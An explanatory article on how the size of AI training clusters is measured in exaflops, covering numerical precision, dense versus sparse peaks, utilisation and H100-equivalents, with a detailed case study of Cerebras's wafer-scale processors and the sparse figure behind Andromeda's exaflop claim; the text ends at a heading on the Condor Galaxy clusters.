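# Wafer-scale AI accelerators and AI training clusters: what exaflop claims measure and how far outsiders can check them

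## How the size of an AI training cluster is counted

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised processors on one site, connected by a fast network so that they can all train the same model. Companies that build one usually give its size in exaflops, the number of billion billion arithmetic operations it could perform each second. Nvidia, the best-known maker of such processors, uses this measure, and so does Cerebras, a Californian company that makes each of its processors from nearly a whole silicon wafer. A company normally calculates the figure by adding up the specifications of its chips, without having to run the machine. Two people using different conventions can correctly get totals for the same machine that differ by a factor of four.

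### Why training needs many chips

People call these processors AI chips, accelerators or GPUs (graphics processing units, because the most common ones developed from hardware for drawing images). Training a model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator has circuits that do little else. Nvidia calls these circuits Tensor Cores, and the H100, which NVIDIA (2022) announced for this kind of work, has 528 of them.

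A model can exceed the memory of a single accelerator. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on simulating AI hardware, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they take up 140 gigabytes, while an H100 holds 80. Training needs even more memory, because the chips must also store a correction for every parameter and the running averages that guide those corrections.

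Time is the harder limit. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained in 2022, took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, which is small by 2026 standards. An H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so one chip would need about 47 years to train it.

Engineers therefore divide the work. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s and split the job in four ways at once, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One way is to put different layers of the model on different chips, which pass their results along in sequence. Another is to have groups of chips work through different batches of text and then pool their corrections after every training step. This pooling makes the network important, because chips do no useful work while they wait for data from other chips. When tens of thousands of GPUs pause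 together, the data center's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts, according to a passage of the paper highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison.

### Operations, and operations per second

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a machine's speed. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second, a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, so it is measured in FLOP, not FLOP/s.

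People often confuse the total number of operations with the number performed per second. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", which mistakes a total for a rate. The common spelling "FLOPs" adds to the confusion because it is used for both. *MLSYSIM* uses it for Chinchilla's total, while Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) uses it for a rate, "390 TFLOPs/GPU".

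### One chip, many peaks

Peak throughput is the highest FLOP/s that hardware could reach in theory. A chip's peak is the number of computing units times the operations each completes per clock tick times the ticks per second. A cluster's peak is that figure times the number of chips. When NVIDIA launched the H100, it explained a sixfold gain over the older A100 this way. The H100 had 22% more units, each completed twice as many operations per tick, and its clock was about 1.3 times as fast. The remaining factor of two came from comparing the H100's 8-bit throughput with the A100's 16-bit throughput.

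Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a chip uses for each number. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares the choice of precision to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as "$15 billion". Shorter numbers lose detail but need less memory and circuitry, so a chip can process more of them per second. Developers trained models mostly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and have since been moving to 8. Newer chips also support 4-bit numbers, and researchers have begun to train with these.

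Nvidia's figures for the H100, in the version for large servers, run as follows.

| Number format | Dense peak (teraFLOP/s) | With Nvidia's sparsity (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34 | – |
| 32-bit | 67 | – |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 495 | 989 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The right-hand column gives sparse figures, in which Nvidia counts the operations a chip skips as well as those it carries out. A dense figure counts only the operations carried out. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so a chip can skip that step if the zeros' locations are recorded. Nvidia's hardware can do this when two of every four values are zero, and it then finishes in half the time. Ordinary training does not arrange its numbers in that pattern, so people who measure training speed compare it with the dense peak.

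NVIDIA lists the sparse figures on the H100's product page, 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8, each with an asterisk. According to a footnote in the datasheet, the starred figures assume sparsity and are halved without it. NVIDIA also gives a sparse figure for a rack of 72 of its newer GB200 chips, 360 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) halves this and divides by 72 to get a usable peak of 2.5 petaFLOP/s per chip.

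Some numbers appear twice in the table because each step down in precision exactly doubles the peak, and so does the credit for sparsity. An unlabeled "1,979 teraFLOP/s" could be the H100's sparse 16-bit peak or its dense 8-bit peak, and "989" is ambiguous too. The figures still match in a list by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, which gives the peaks to one more digit.

In 2022 NVIDIA wrote that 256 linked H100s could supply "one exaFLOP of FP8 sparse AI compute". FP8 is an 8-bit number format, and "sparse" means the figure includes multiplications by zero that the chips skip. Without those, the same 256 chips have a peak of 0.5 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits, 0.25 at 16 bits and about 0.017 at 32 bits. NVIDIA labelled its claim properly, but a newspaper that shortens it to "an exaflop machine" leaves out the details needed to check it.

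Doubling peak throughput does not necessarily double training speed. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of low-precision training on consumer and data-center GPUs, found that moving from 16 to 8 bits sped up training by about 50% for sufficiently large models. Fixed overheads reduced the gain for small models, and even in large ones some stored values stay at 16 bits.

### How much of the peak a training run gets

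Utilisation is the share of dense peak throughput that a real training run achieves. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed per second by the FLOP required per token, then dividing by the peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule for estimating FLOP per token: about six operations for each parameter, plus a smaller term that depends on the length of the text. Two of the six are a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass through the model, and the other four or so are in the backward pass, when the system calculates its corrections.

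The results are well below 100%. In the same guide, a 7-billion-parameter model reaches 57% on eight A100s, and a 13-billion-parameter model reaches 52% on sixteen. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 43% on about 8,000 H100s and 41% on about 16,000, and attributes the drop to smaller batches of text for each group of chips. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% when they estimate how large a machine a given training run needed.

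Much of the loss comes from moving data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the loss from exchanging parameters and corrections as 10–15% with only 64 GPUs, and warns that scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower. Inside a chip, computing units can also sit idle while data moves to and from memory. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), the "GPU utilisation" on an operator's screen may stay high even when this slows training, so a data center's report of busy chips does not show how much useful training they are doing.

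A published percentage can include repeated work, because systems often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. According to *MLSYSIM*, Google's PaLM model, trained on 6,144 of the company's own chips, reached 57.8% with the repeated work counted and 46.2% without it. The lower figure measures how fast training advanced.

The choice of peak matters more. Meta trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model at 8-bit precision on 32,000 GPUs and reported 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU. Meta did not name the chip in its post. If it was the H100, the same speed is 39% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the 8-bit peak. Researchers differ on which peak to use. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* divides by the peak for the precision in use, while *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides by the 16-bit peak even when the chips compute at 4 bits.

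### From a cluster to a training run

These quantities fit together in one formula:

**training compute = number of chips × dense peak per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Take 10,000 H100s that train for 90 days at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. The dense peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or 9.89 exaFLOP/s for the cluster. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. So:

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

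A marketing department could call the same cluster a 39.6-exaflop machine by quoting the sparse 8-bit figure. Putting that number into the formula with the same 40% utilisation would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, four times too much. The peak and the utilisation must refer to the same precision for their product to be meaningful. A wrong guess at the utilisation also changes the result in proportion, so assuming 20% instead of 40% would give only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

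The European Commission (2025) calls this the hardware-based approach in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. In one of its examples, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, 370,000 hours of H100 time count as 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the full dense 16-bit peak, that many hours would come to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the example implies a utilisation of about 49%, higher than Meta achieved with Llama 3.

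The same total can also be calculated from the model, without any details of the machine, by a method that *Training compute thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) calls parameter-based. The method multiplies six operations by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, that is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Where a developer publishes both the model's size and the details of the cluster, an outsider can calculate the total both ways and check whether the results agree.

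### H100-equivalents

Clusters contain different chips, so analysts often convert their size to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same dense peak. The research organisation Epoch AI bases this conversion on 8-bit operations per second (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

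Converting a cluster to H100-equivalents gives the same count at 16 bits as at 8 only if its chips, like the H100, double their peak speed at 8 bits. Some chips don't, including those in Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Its 37,632 AMD chips have a combined peak of 1.44 × 10^19 operations per second at either precision. Epoch AI divides this by the H100's 8-bit peak and lists Frontier at 7,283 H100-equivalents, which is a fair count for training at 8 bits. For training at 16 bits, it is fairer to divide by the H100's 16-bit peak, which gives about 14,570.

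The choice of unit can also change comparisons between countries. Pilz and colleagues count 850,000 H100-equivalents in the American systems in their dataset and 110,000 in the Chinese ones, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Their totals in FLOP/s, a unit they generally use only for 16-bit throughput, are 9.1 × 10^20 and 1.9 × 10^20, a ratio of less than five to one. The ratios probably differ because a larger share of the Chinese capacity consists of chips without a faster 8-bit mode or systems with no known 8-bit figure.

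Epoch AI warns that the H100 equivalent "isn't a well defined measurement" and offers it as a rough sense of scale. The H100 is also ageing, and by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The unit is still used because readers need a fixed reference, and an old chip works as well as a new one provided the numerical precision is stated.

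### What a size claim leaves open

A bare figure in exaflops or H100-equivalents leaves five questions unanswered.

1. **Which precision?** Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the H100's peak. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* notes, so a 4-bit headline for a newer machine has no direct H100 counterpart. Developers usually do not report the precision they train with either.

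2. **Dense or sparse?** For Nvidia's chips the answer is worth a factor of two. Another maker may credit skipped zeros by a different rule, so halving is not a correction for everybody's figures.

3. **Peak or measured?** The training runs described above got roughly 40% to 57% of the dense 16-bit peak. Software plays a part as well as the network. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X is less useful for large-scale training than the H100, despite its higher theoretical performance.

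4. **One site or several?** Pilz and colleagues considered drawing the line at a building, a campus, a fixed distance or nowhere at all, and settled on the campus. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models across several campuses. Conversely, as Epoch AI points out, the owner of a single huge data center may not use it as one training cluster.

5. **Running or planned?** In March 2025, 113 of the 825 entries in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues were plans. The planned systems accounted for 920,000 H100s, more than the 830,000 H100s and closely related H200s in systems that the researchers had confirmed as operational.

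## 2019 to 2022: the wafer-sized processor and its first exaflop figure

Cerebras unveiled its first processor in August 2019 and its first "exaflop" computer, Andromeda, in November 2022. For most of the time between, the company did not publish how many operations per second its processors could perform. When it did, it gave a dense figure and a sparse figure ten times as large, which also counts operations skipped because they involve zeros. Andromeda's exaflop comes from the sparse figure. Counting skipped operations only doubles the peak of an Nvidia chip, and the factor is much larger at Cerebras because of how a wafer-sized processor works.

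### Making one chip from a wafer

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across, and then cut them apart into separate chips. One reason is the reticle limit, the largest area that the printing equipment can expose at once. Circuits are difficult to connect across the edge of that area, according to Cutress (2021) in *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*. The largest AI chip from any company other than Cerebras at the time measured about 826 square millimeters.

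The other reason is defects. Every wafer has some flaws, and a manufacturer that cuts it up can throw away the bad chips and sell the rest. A processor that takes up the whole wafer is almost certain to contain faulty parts, as Data Center Dynamics' *At 15kW, wafer-scale AI prototype will need revolutionary cooling too* points out. In *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems*, Kundu, Kaur and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier attempt to get around this problem by Trilogy Systems, which set out in 1980 to build a mainframe computer this way and produced a chip 2.5 inches on a side.

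Cerebras' chip, the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE), is 8.5 inches on a side. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints 84 identical blocks of circuitry, called dies, in a 7-by-12 grid on a wafer, then trims off only the wafer's round edge and leaves the dies joined. A saw would normally cut along the narrow strips between dies, called scribe lines. Cerebras and TSMC developed a way to lay wires across these strips. The wires are less than a millimeter long, and the second-generation chip, the WSE-2, has more than a million of them.

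Small cores solve most of the defect problem. A core is a unit that can carry out instructions on its own, and the WSE-2 has 850,000 of them, each about a fifth of a millimeter across. A flaw that ruins one core removes very little of the chip's computing capacity. Nvidia also builds in spares, but its units are far larger. The H100 has 144, of which 132 must work, according to Willison's *100x Defect Tolerance*. Cerebras adds extra rows of cores and extra connections between them. It shuts down each faulty core and reroutes the connections to a spare, so that software can still treat the cores as a complete rectangular grid.

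Cerebras began with 1.5% more cores than it needed and later told Cutress that this was far too many, because TSMC's process produced so few defects. The company could therefore claim a 100% yield, meaning that it can use every wafer. The number of working cores may still differ from the advertised number. Cerebras advertised 400,000 cores for the WSE-1, its first chip, but *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine with about 380,000, which reduces peak throughput in proportion.

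### Memory, network, power and cooling

A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, and moving the data takes time. In an August 2022 talk, published in writing as Cerebras (2023), Cerebras' chief hardware architect, Sean Lie, said that a typical accelerator's computing circuits can take in data about 100 times faster than its memory can supply it. The circuits must therefore use each number in about 100 calculations to avoid sitting idle. Multiplying two large grids of numbers allows that much reuse, but many other calculations do not.

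Cerebras gives each core 48 kilobytes of local memory, which takes up half of the core's area. In each clock cycle, a core can read 16 bytes and write 8, enough to keep its four multiply-add units busy even if they use each number only once. The cores share no memory and exchange data through a wafer-wide network, in which each core has a router linked to its four neighbors. A message consists of a 16-bit number and 16 bits of control information, and moves one core per cycle. When it arrives, the control information determines which instructions the receiving core runs.

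Rocki and colleagues, at Cerebras and a US Department of Energy laboratory, used a WSE-1 to solve a system of equations of the kind used in fluid simulations, on a grid of about 550 million points. The chip sustained 0.86 petaFLOP/s, about one third of its peak. On a standard test with similar demands, the 20 best-performing supercomputers reached only 0.5% to 3.1% of their peaks. The comparison favors Cerebras in one respect, because its calculation ran mostly on 16-bit numbers. The problem also had to fit into the wafer's 18 gigabytes of memory. Unlike most exaflop figures in this field, however, the 0.86 petaFLOP/s is a measured speed.

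A chip of this size draws about 15 kilowatts. Cerebras sends the current straight through the circuit board to every part of the wafer, because a normal board brings current in from the sides and does not have enough copper to carry that much. Water carries away the heat through a metal plate on the other side of the wafer. The silicon and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, which would crack the wafer. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* describes Cerebras's flexible connector, which sits between the two and absorbs most of the movement.

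Cerebras sells each chip inside a complete system about a third of a rack high, the CS-1 for the WSE-1 and the CS-2 for the WSE-2. Most of the figures below come from Cutress.

| | WSE-1 | WSE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2019 | April 2021 |
| TSMC process | 16 nanometers | 7 nanometers |
| Area | 46,225 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| Transistors | 1.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| Cores (advertised) | 400,000 | 850,000 |
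| Memory on the wafer | 18 gigabytes | 40 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 9 petabytes/s | 20 petabytes/s |
| Network bandwidth | 100 petabits/s | 220 petabits/s |
| Peak power of the system | about 23 kilowatts | about 23 kilowatts |
| Price of the system | $2–3 million | "several" million dollars |
| Dense 16-bit peak | about 2.6 petaFLOP/s (inferred) | 7.5 petaFLOP/s |

Rocki and colleagues do not state the peak speed, but they report the measured speed in their experiment and say it was about a third of the peak, which implies a peak of about 2.6 petaFLOP/s.

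### Weight streaming

On the first systems, Cerebras' software placed an entire model on the wafer and gave each layer its own region of cores. The WSE-2's 40 gigabytes can hold about 20 billion parameters at 16 bits each. According to Gwennap in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, that was enough in 2022 for nearly all AI models, but not the largest. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Hall, Schreiber and Lie calculate in *Training Giant Neural Networks Using Weight Streaming on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Systems* that its weights (most of its parameters), together with their corrections and running averages, take up 2.8 terabytes during training.

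Cerebras announced weight streaming in August 2021. This method stores the weights outside the wafer and sends them in one layer at a time. It needs two more pieces of equipment. MemoryX is a large store for the weights, with its own processors to update them, and SwarmX is a network that links MemoryX to one or more CS-2s.

1. Each CS-2 receives a different share of the current batch of text. Its wafer holds the intermediate results for that text, called activations.
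2. MemoryX sends out the weights of the first layer, and SwarmX delivers a copy to every CS-2.
3. On each wafer, the network passes every weight down a column of cores. Each core in the column multiplies the weight by the activations in its own memory, adds the products to running totals and discards the weight.
4. The cores in each row combine their totals. The sums are the layer's output, and they stay on the wafer as the input to the next layer.
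5. After the last layer, the process runs in reverse. MemoryX sends the weights a second time, and each CS-2 works out a correction for every weight from its own share of the text.
6. SwarmX adds up the corrections from all the systems on the way back. MemoryX receives a single total, updates the weights and starts on the next batch.

Because the wafer never stores the weights, only the capacity of MemoryX limits the size of the model. Cerebras offered it with up to 2.4 petabytes, enough for 120 trillion parameters at the 20 bytes each that Hall and colleagues allow. The method also makes it easy to add machines, because every CS-2 in a cluster runs the whole model on its own share of the text. Meta had to divide Llama 3 among its GPUs in four ways at once.

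The drawback is that all the weights must pass through each system's external connection twice per batch. GPT-3's weights come to 2.8 terabits at 16 bits each, and a CS-2 can take in 1.2 terabits a second, so the two passes last 4.7 seconds. One batch of 3.2 million tokens requires about 3.4 × 10^18 operations. A single CS-2 running at its full dense peak would need seven and a half minutes to perform them, so the transfer time hardly matters. Sixteen systems would need 28 seconds, still much longer than the transfer. But AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2021 Live Blog* (2021) recorded Cerebras's promise of nearly proportional gains for up to 192 systems, and 192 systems at full peak would finish the calculations in 2.3 seconds. The connection would then limit the speed, unless the batches were larger or the chips ran at less than half their peak.

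### The figure that Cerebras did not give

In August 2019 Cerebras presented the WSE-1 at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers, and gave its core count, transistor count and memory capacity. Someone in the audience asked for the clock rate, and AnandTech recorded the answer as "Not disclosed", so outsiders could not calculate the chip's peak performance. AIwire (2019) said it hoped to learn the clock rate and the whole system's power consumption in November.

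In their 2020 paper Rocki and colleagues stated that a core performs up to eight 16-bit operations per tick, but added only that the peak depends on the number of cores in use, the clock rate and the power settings. A reader could have worked backwards from "about one third" to 2.6 petaFLOP/s, and from there to a clock of roughly 0.85 gigahertz. Then in August 2022 Lie gave the missing values for the WSE-2. A core has four multiply-add units and runs at 1.1 gigahertz, and each unit performs two operations per tick. So:

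850,000 cores × 8 operations × (1.1 × 10^9) ticks per second ≈ 7.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Lie also stated the result, 7.5 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits. Linley Gwennap, a chip analyst who wrote about the talk the following month, gives the same figure. He explains that Cerebras had withheld it for years because the chip, despite its enormous total, does poorly against the leading GPUs per watt and per unit of area.

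Outsiders cannot check the motive Gwennap infers, but they can easily check the arithmetic behind it. The WSE-2's dense 16-bit peak is 0.16 teraFLOP/s per square millimeter. Nvidia's A100, released a year earlier, reaches about 0.38, and the H100, at 814 square millimeters, reaches 1.2. (US export controls later set a legal limit on a similar ratio.) Kundu and colleagues list Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s at 10.4 kilowatts. That server has a dense peak of 7.9 petaFLOP/s, slightly more than a CS-2's, and draws less than half the power. At 16 bits, one wafer counts as 7.6 H100-equivalents.

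Gwennap doesn't think this makes the WSE-2 a bad chip. Memory often limits large models more than arithmetic does, and each of the WSE-2's multiply-add units can draw on 12 kilobytes of data at full speed, against 128 bytes for the corresponding unit in the H100. Rocki and colleagues' experiment supports this for physics simulations. Most of Cerebras' customers at the time also did that kind of work. Gwennap mentions national laboratories and drug companies, and describes the AI applications as niche. Training language models mainly means multiplying large matrices, and GPUs already reach 40% or more of a higher peak on that task, so the memory advantage matters less.

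### Andromeda

On November 14, 2022, Cerebras announced Andromeda, a cluster of 16 CS-2s in a data center in Santa Clara, California. Cerebras (2022) wrote in its launch statement that the machine "delivers more than 1 Exaflop of AI compute and 120 Petaflops of dense compute". The dense figure is at 16 bits. The company did not explain there that "AI compute" is a sparse figure, but its blog post two weeks later, *SC22 is a Wrap!* (2022), used the clearer wording "more than an exaFLOP of sparse AI compute".

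The dense figure is correct as a peak, since 16 systems at 7.5 petaFLOP/s each give 120 petaFLOP/s. An exaflop shared among 16 systems is 62.5 petaFLOP/s each, about eight times the dense peak. In August, Lie had claimed 75 petaFLOP/s of sparse performance per chip, ten times the dense value. That would put Andromeda at 1.2 exaFLOP/s, which explains the "more than" in the exaflop claim.

Journalists reported the two figures with varying care. VentureBeat's headline gave only the exaflop, but the article quoted Cerebras' chief executive, Andrew Feldman, giving both. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras Reveals Andromeda, a 13.5 Million Core AI Supercomputer* gave them as up to one exaflop of AI computing "or 120 Petaflops of 16-bit half-precision". Both figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, though this wording suggests that the exaflop refers to a shorter number format. The exaflop figure is higher only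 because it includes multiplications by zero that the hardware skips.

Cerebras also compared Andromeda with Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer that had just become the first to pass an exaflop at 64 bits. In its launch statement, Cerebras said Andromeda had 1.6 times as many cores as Frontier, 13.5 million against 8.7 million. But cores of different designs are not comparable, and Frontier's dense peak at 16 bits is 14.4 exaFLOP/s, 120 times Andromeda's. Cerebras also equated Andromeda's core count with that of 1,953 A100s, but fewer than 400 A100s have the same dense peak as Andromeda.

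"They're a bigger machine. We're not beating them," Feldman told Reuters about Frontier, as ETCentric's *Cerebras Supercomputer Calculates at 1 Exaflop per Second* reports. He pointed to the cost, which was $600 million for Frontier and less than $35 million for Andromeda. Which machine offers more performance per dollar depends on how operations are counted. In dense 16-bit operations, Frontier offers about 24 petaFLOP/s per million dollars and Andromeda about 3.4. Using the sparse exaflop figure for Andromeda but the dense figure for Frontier puts Andromeda slightly ahead, at 29.

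The measured result in the launch statement came from Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who reported that a model of virus genomes trained 15.87 times as fast on 16 CS-2s as on one. This is very good scaling, and it supports the claim that weight streaming makes clusters simple to extend. But it does not measure utilisation, because a cluster can scale perfectly while every chip in it runs far below its peak.

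### How many zeros the exaflop needs

Suppose a layer of a model needs N multiplications and a share s of its weights are zero. A chip that skips every zero performs only (1 − s) × N multiplications, so it can finish at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Applied to Andromeda's dense peak, this gives:

| Zeros among the weights | Greatest possible speed-up | Andromeda's "exaflops" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.12 |
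| 50% | 2 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.48 |
| 87.5% | 8 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.4 |

The headline figure thus assumes a model in which roughly seven out of eight weights are zero, and Lie's 75 petaFLOP/s assumes nine out of ten.

Ordinary models have almost no weights that are exactly zero, so whoever trains the model has to create the zeros by choosing which connections in the network to switch off. Nvidia's chips need the zeros in the two-in-four pattern because the hardware is designed to process numbers in regular blocks. This pattern restricts which connections the model can keep, and the restriction does more harm as the share of zeros rises.

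Cerebras' chips can skip zeros even when they are scattered irregularly among the weights, a pattern engineers call unstructured sparsity. Under weight streaming, each weight that reaches a core triggers a round of multiplications. The sender leaves out the zeros, so the cores do no multiplications for them. The memory beside each core makes this possible. With scattered zeros, a chip has to fetch data in an irregular order and can reuse little of it. According to *MediSwift* (2024), a study of sparse language models for medicine, this causes long delays when the data is stored off the chip.

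The tenfold factor predates the dense figure it multiplies. Cerebras promised a "10x weight sparsity speedup" on a slide at Hot Chips in 2021, a year before Lie's talk. Hall and colleagues also projected that a cluster of CS-2s could use sparsity to train a model the size of GPT-3 in one day. Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Performing them in one day would take 486 CS-2s at their full dense peak, or 49 if nine out of ten weights were zero. Andromeda would need 30 days at its full dense peak, but a reader who took "one exaflop" at face value would expect it to need less than four.

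### What experiments with sparse training found

In the most direct test, Cerebras' own researchers, Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPDF*, trained two language models on CS-2s, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before training, they set a random 50% or 75% of the weights in the main matrices to zero, then kept them at zero during training. Afterwards they let those weights change and briefly trained the full model on a particular task, such as writing restaurant descriptions or summarising financial news.

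With 75% zeros, the formula allows a fourfold saving. The larger model needed 2.5 times fewer operations and the smaller one only about 1.65 times fewer, because some of the work does not involve the matrices with the zeros in them. In the larger model, this other work made up about 20% of the total. If d is that share, the saving for the whole run is:

**1 / (d + (1 − d) × (1 − s))**

With d at 0.2 and s at 0.75, this gives a 2.5-fold saving, as Thangarasa and colleagues report. With 90% zeros the saving would be 3.6-fold, and it could not exceed fivefold even with no weights left. A very large model would do better, because the share of other work shrinks as models grow, but an eightfold saving at 90% zeros would require the matrices to account for more than 97% of all operations.

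The loss of quality depended on the task. In three tasks, the model had to turn structured data into sentences. The larger model started with scores of 48 to 68 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares a text with one written by a person, and lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points with 75% zeros. It did much worse on summaries. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 8.3 to 9.2 with 50% zeros and to 11.0 with 75%.

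On the hardest task, the larger model's perplexity rose by 33% and the smaller one's by 28%, which suggests that zeros affect larger models more. Thangarasa and colleagues conclude that larger models are less affected, based on the increases in points, which were 2.7 for the larger model and 3.8 for the smaller. The two comparisons differ because the larger model started from a much lower perplexity.

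The researchers counted the operations they had saved but did not report how long sparse training took compared with dense training. They measured a speed-up only for a single matrix multiplication of the size found in GPT-3. They also kept the zeros in fixed positions because the CS-2's software supported nothing else at the time, although methods that move the zeros during training often give better models. Cerebras had written in its launch statement for Andromeda that the machine could exploit "static and dynamic sparsity" and train models with more than 90% zeros "to state-of-the-art accuracy", but it did not name such a model.

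A partly independent group from Cerebras, Neural Magic (a software company) and IST Austria (a research institute) went further the year after. In *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment*, Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2, an already trained 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They removed the weights that seemed to matter least, then trained the remaining ones on eight CS-3s, the successor to the CS-2.

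| Version of Llama 2 | Average score | Code | Common sense | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.1 | 16.4 | 63.5 | 46.5 |
| 50% zeros, retrained | 40.5 | 17.5 | 61.6 | 42.5 |
| 70% zeros, retrained | 38.7 | 17.5 | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| 70% zeros, not retrained | about 14 | 0 | about 42 | about 1 |

After retraining, the model recovered to 96% of its original average score with half its weights set to zero, and to 92% with 70% set to zero. The 70% version lost almost a fifth of its score for world knowledge, but its score for code rose, probably because the researchers had added Python programs to the training text. After further training for specific uses, this version matched the original at chat and beat it at writing code.

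This experiment is weaker evidence for the exaflop claim than it appears. Meta had already trained the model with all its weights on 2 trillion tokens. The sparse training used another 45 billion tokens for the 50% version and a further 100 billion to reach 70%, so it added to the total training compute. It reduced only the computation needed later to run the model. Agarwalla and colleagues write that the acceleration of training "closely matches theoretical scaling", but they too demonstrate it on one matrix multiplication.

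*Towards Structured Dynamic Sparse Pre-Training of BERT* (2021), a paper from outside Cerebras, tested training with some weights set to zero and changed which ones were zero as training went on. It reports better results than dense training for the same amount of compute on BERT, a small language model from 2018. It also notes that the method had not been widely adopted for large language models because the results had been too limited.

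The published experiments reach 70% to 75% zeros in language models, with noticeably worse results on the harder tasks. The largest reduction in operations over a whole training run is a factor of 2.5. If a CS-2 converted all of that reduction into speed, Andromeda would match a dense machine with a peak of 0.3 exaFLOP/s. That speedup is more than Nvidia's fixed pattern can offer even in theory, but 0.3 exaFLOP/s is less than a third of the advertised figure.

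### Whether skipped zeros should count

Cerebras has a reasonable case for publishing a sparse figure. Its chips skip the zeros, and in the tests on single multiplications the time fell almost as much as theory allows. A GPU gains little or nothing from scattered zeros because it has to process them too. For a model with 90% of its weights set to zero at random, it would be fair to compare a CS-2's sparse figure with a GPU's dense one, because the GPU would have to do ten times the arithmetic to get the same result. Hall and colleagues add that models were growing so fast that nobody could afford to keep training them densely, and they cite research on image models in which 90% of the parameters could be removed without loss of accuracy.

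The buyer has to supply the sparse model, which is difficult. Thangarasa and colleagues write that searching for a good set of connections to keep takes a lot of computation, and that methods needing less often fall short of the dense model's accuracy. They compared their sparse models with dense ones of the same size. A buyer with a fixed budget could instead train a smaller dense model with the same number of operations, on any hardware. A sparse figure counts in full only if the sparse model also outperforms this smaller dense model.

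It also has no natural upper limit. Nvidia's sparse figures are always twice the dense ones, whereas Cerebras's depend as much on the model it assumes as on the hardware. Lie said the WSE-2 delivers 75 petaFLOP/s "and potentially even more with higher sparsity". By the same reasoning, Cerebras could have announced Andromeda as a 2.4-exaflop machine by assuming 95% zeros. It kept using such figures for its next clusters, Condor Galaxy.

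Readers who miss this convention, including specialists, can make large errors. Kundu and colleagues compare a rack of two CS-3s with a rack of 32 H100s and find that the CS-3 rack has 7.8 times the 16-bit peak. They use the dense value of about 1 petaFLOP/s for each H100, but for each CS-3 they use Cerebras' headline figure of 125 petaFLOP/s without asking whether it includes skipped zeros. The same method would give two CS-2s a peak of 150 petaFLOP/s, nearly five times that of the H100 rack, whereas on dense figures the H100 rack has twice the peak of the two CS-2s.

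## 2023 to 2024: the Condor Galaxy clusters, as announced and as built

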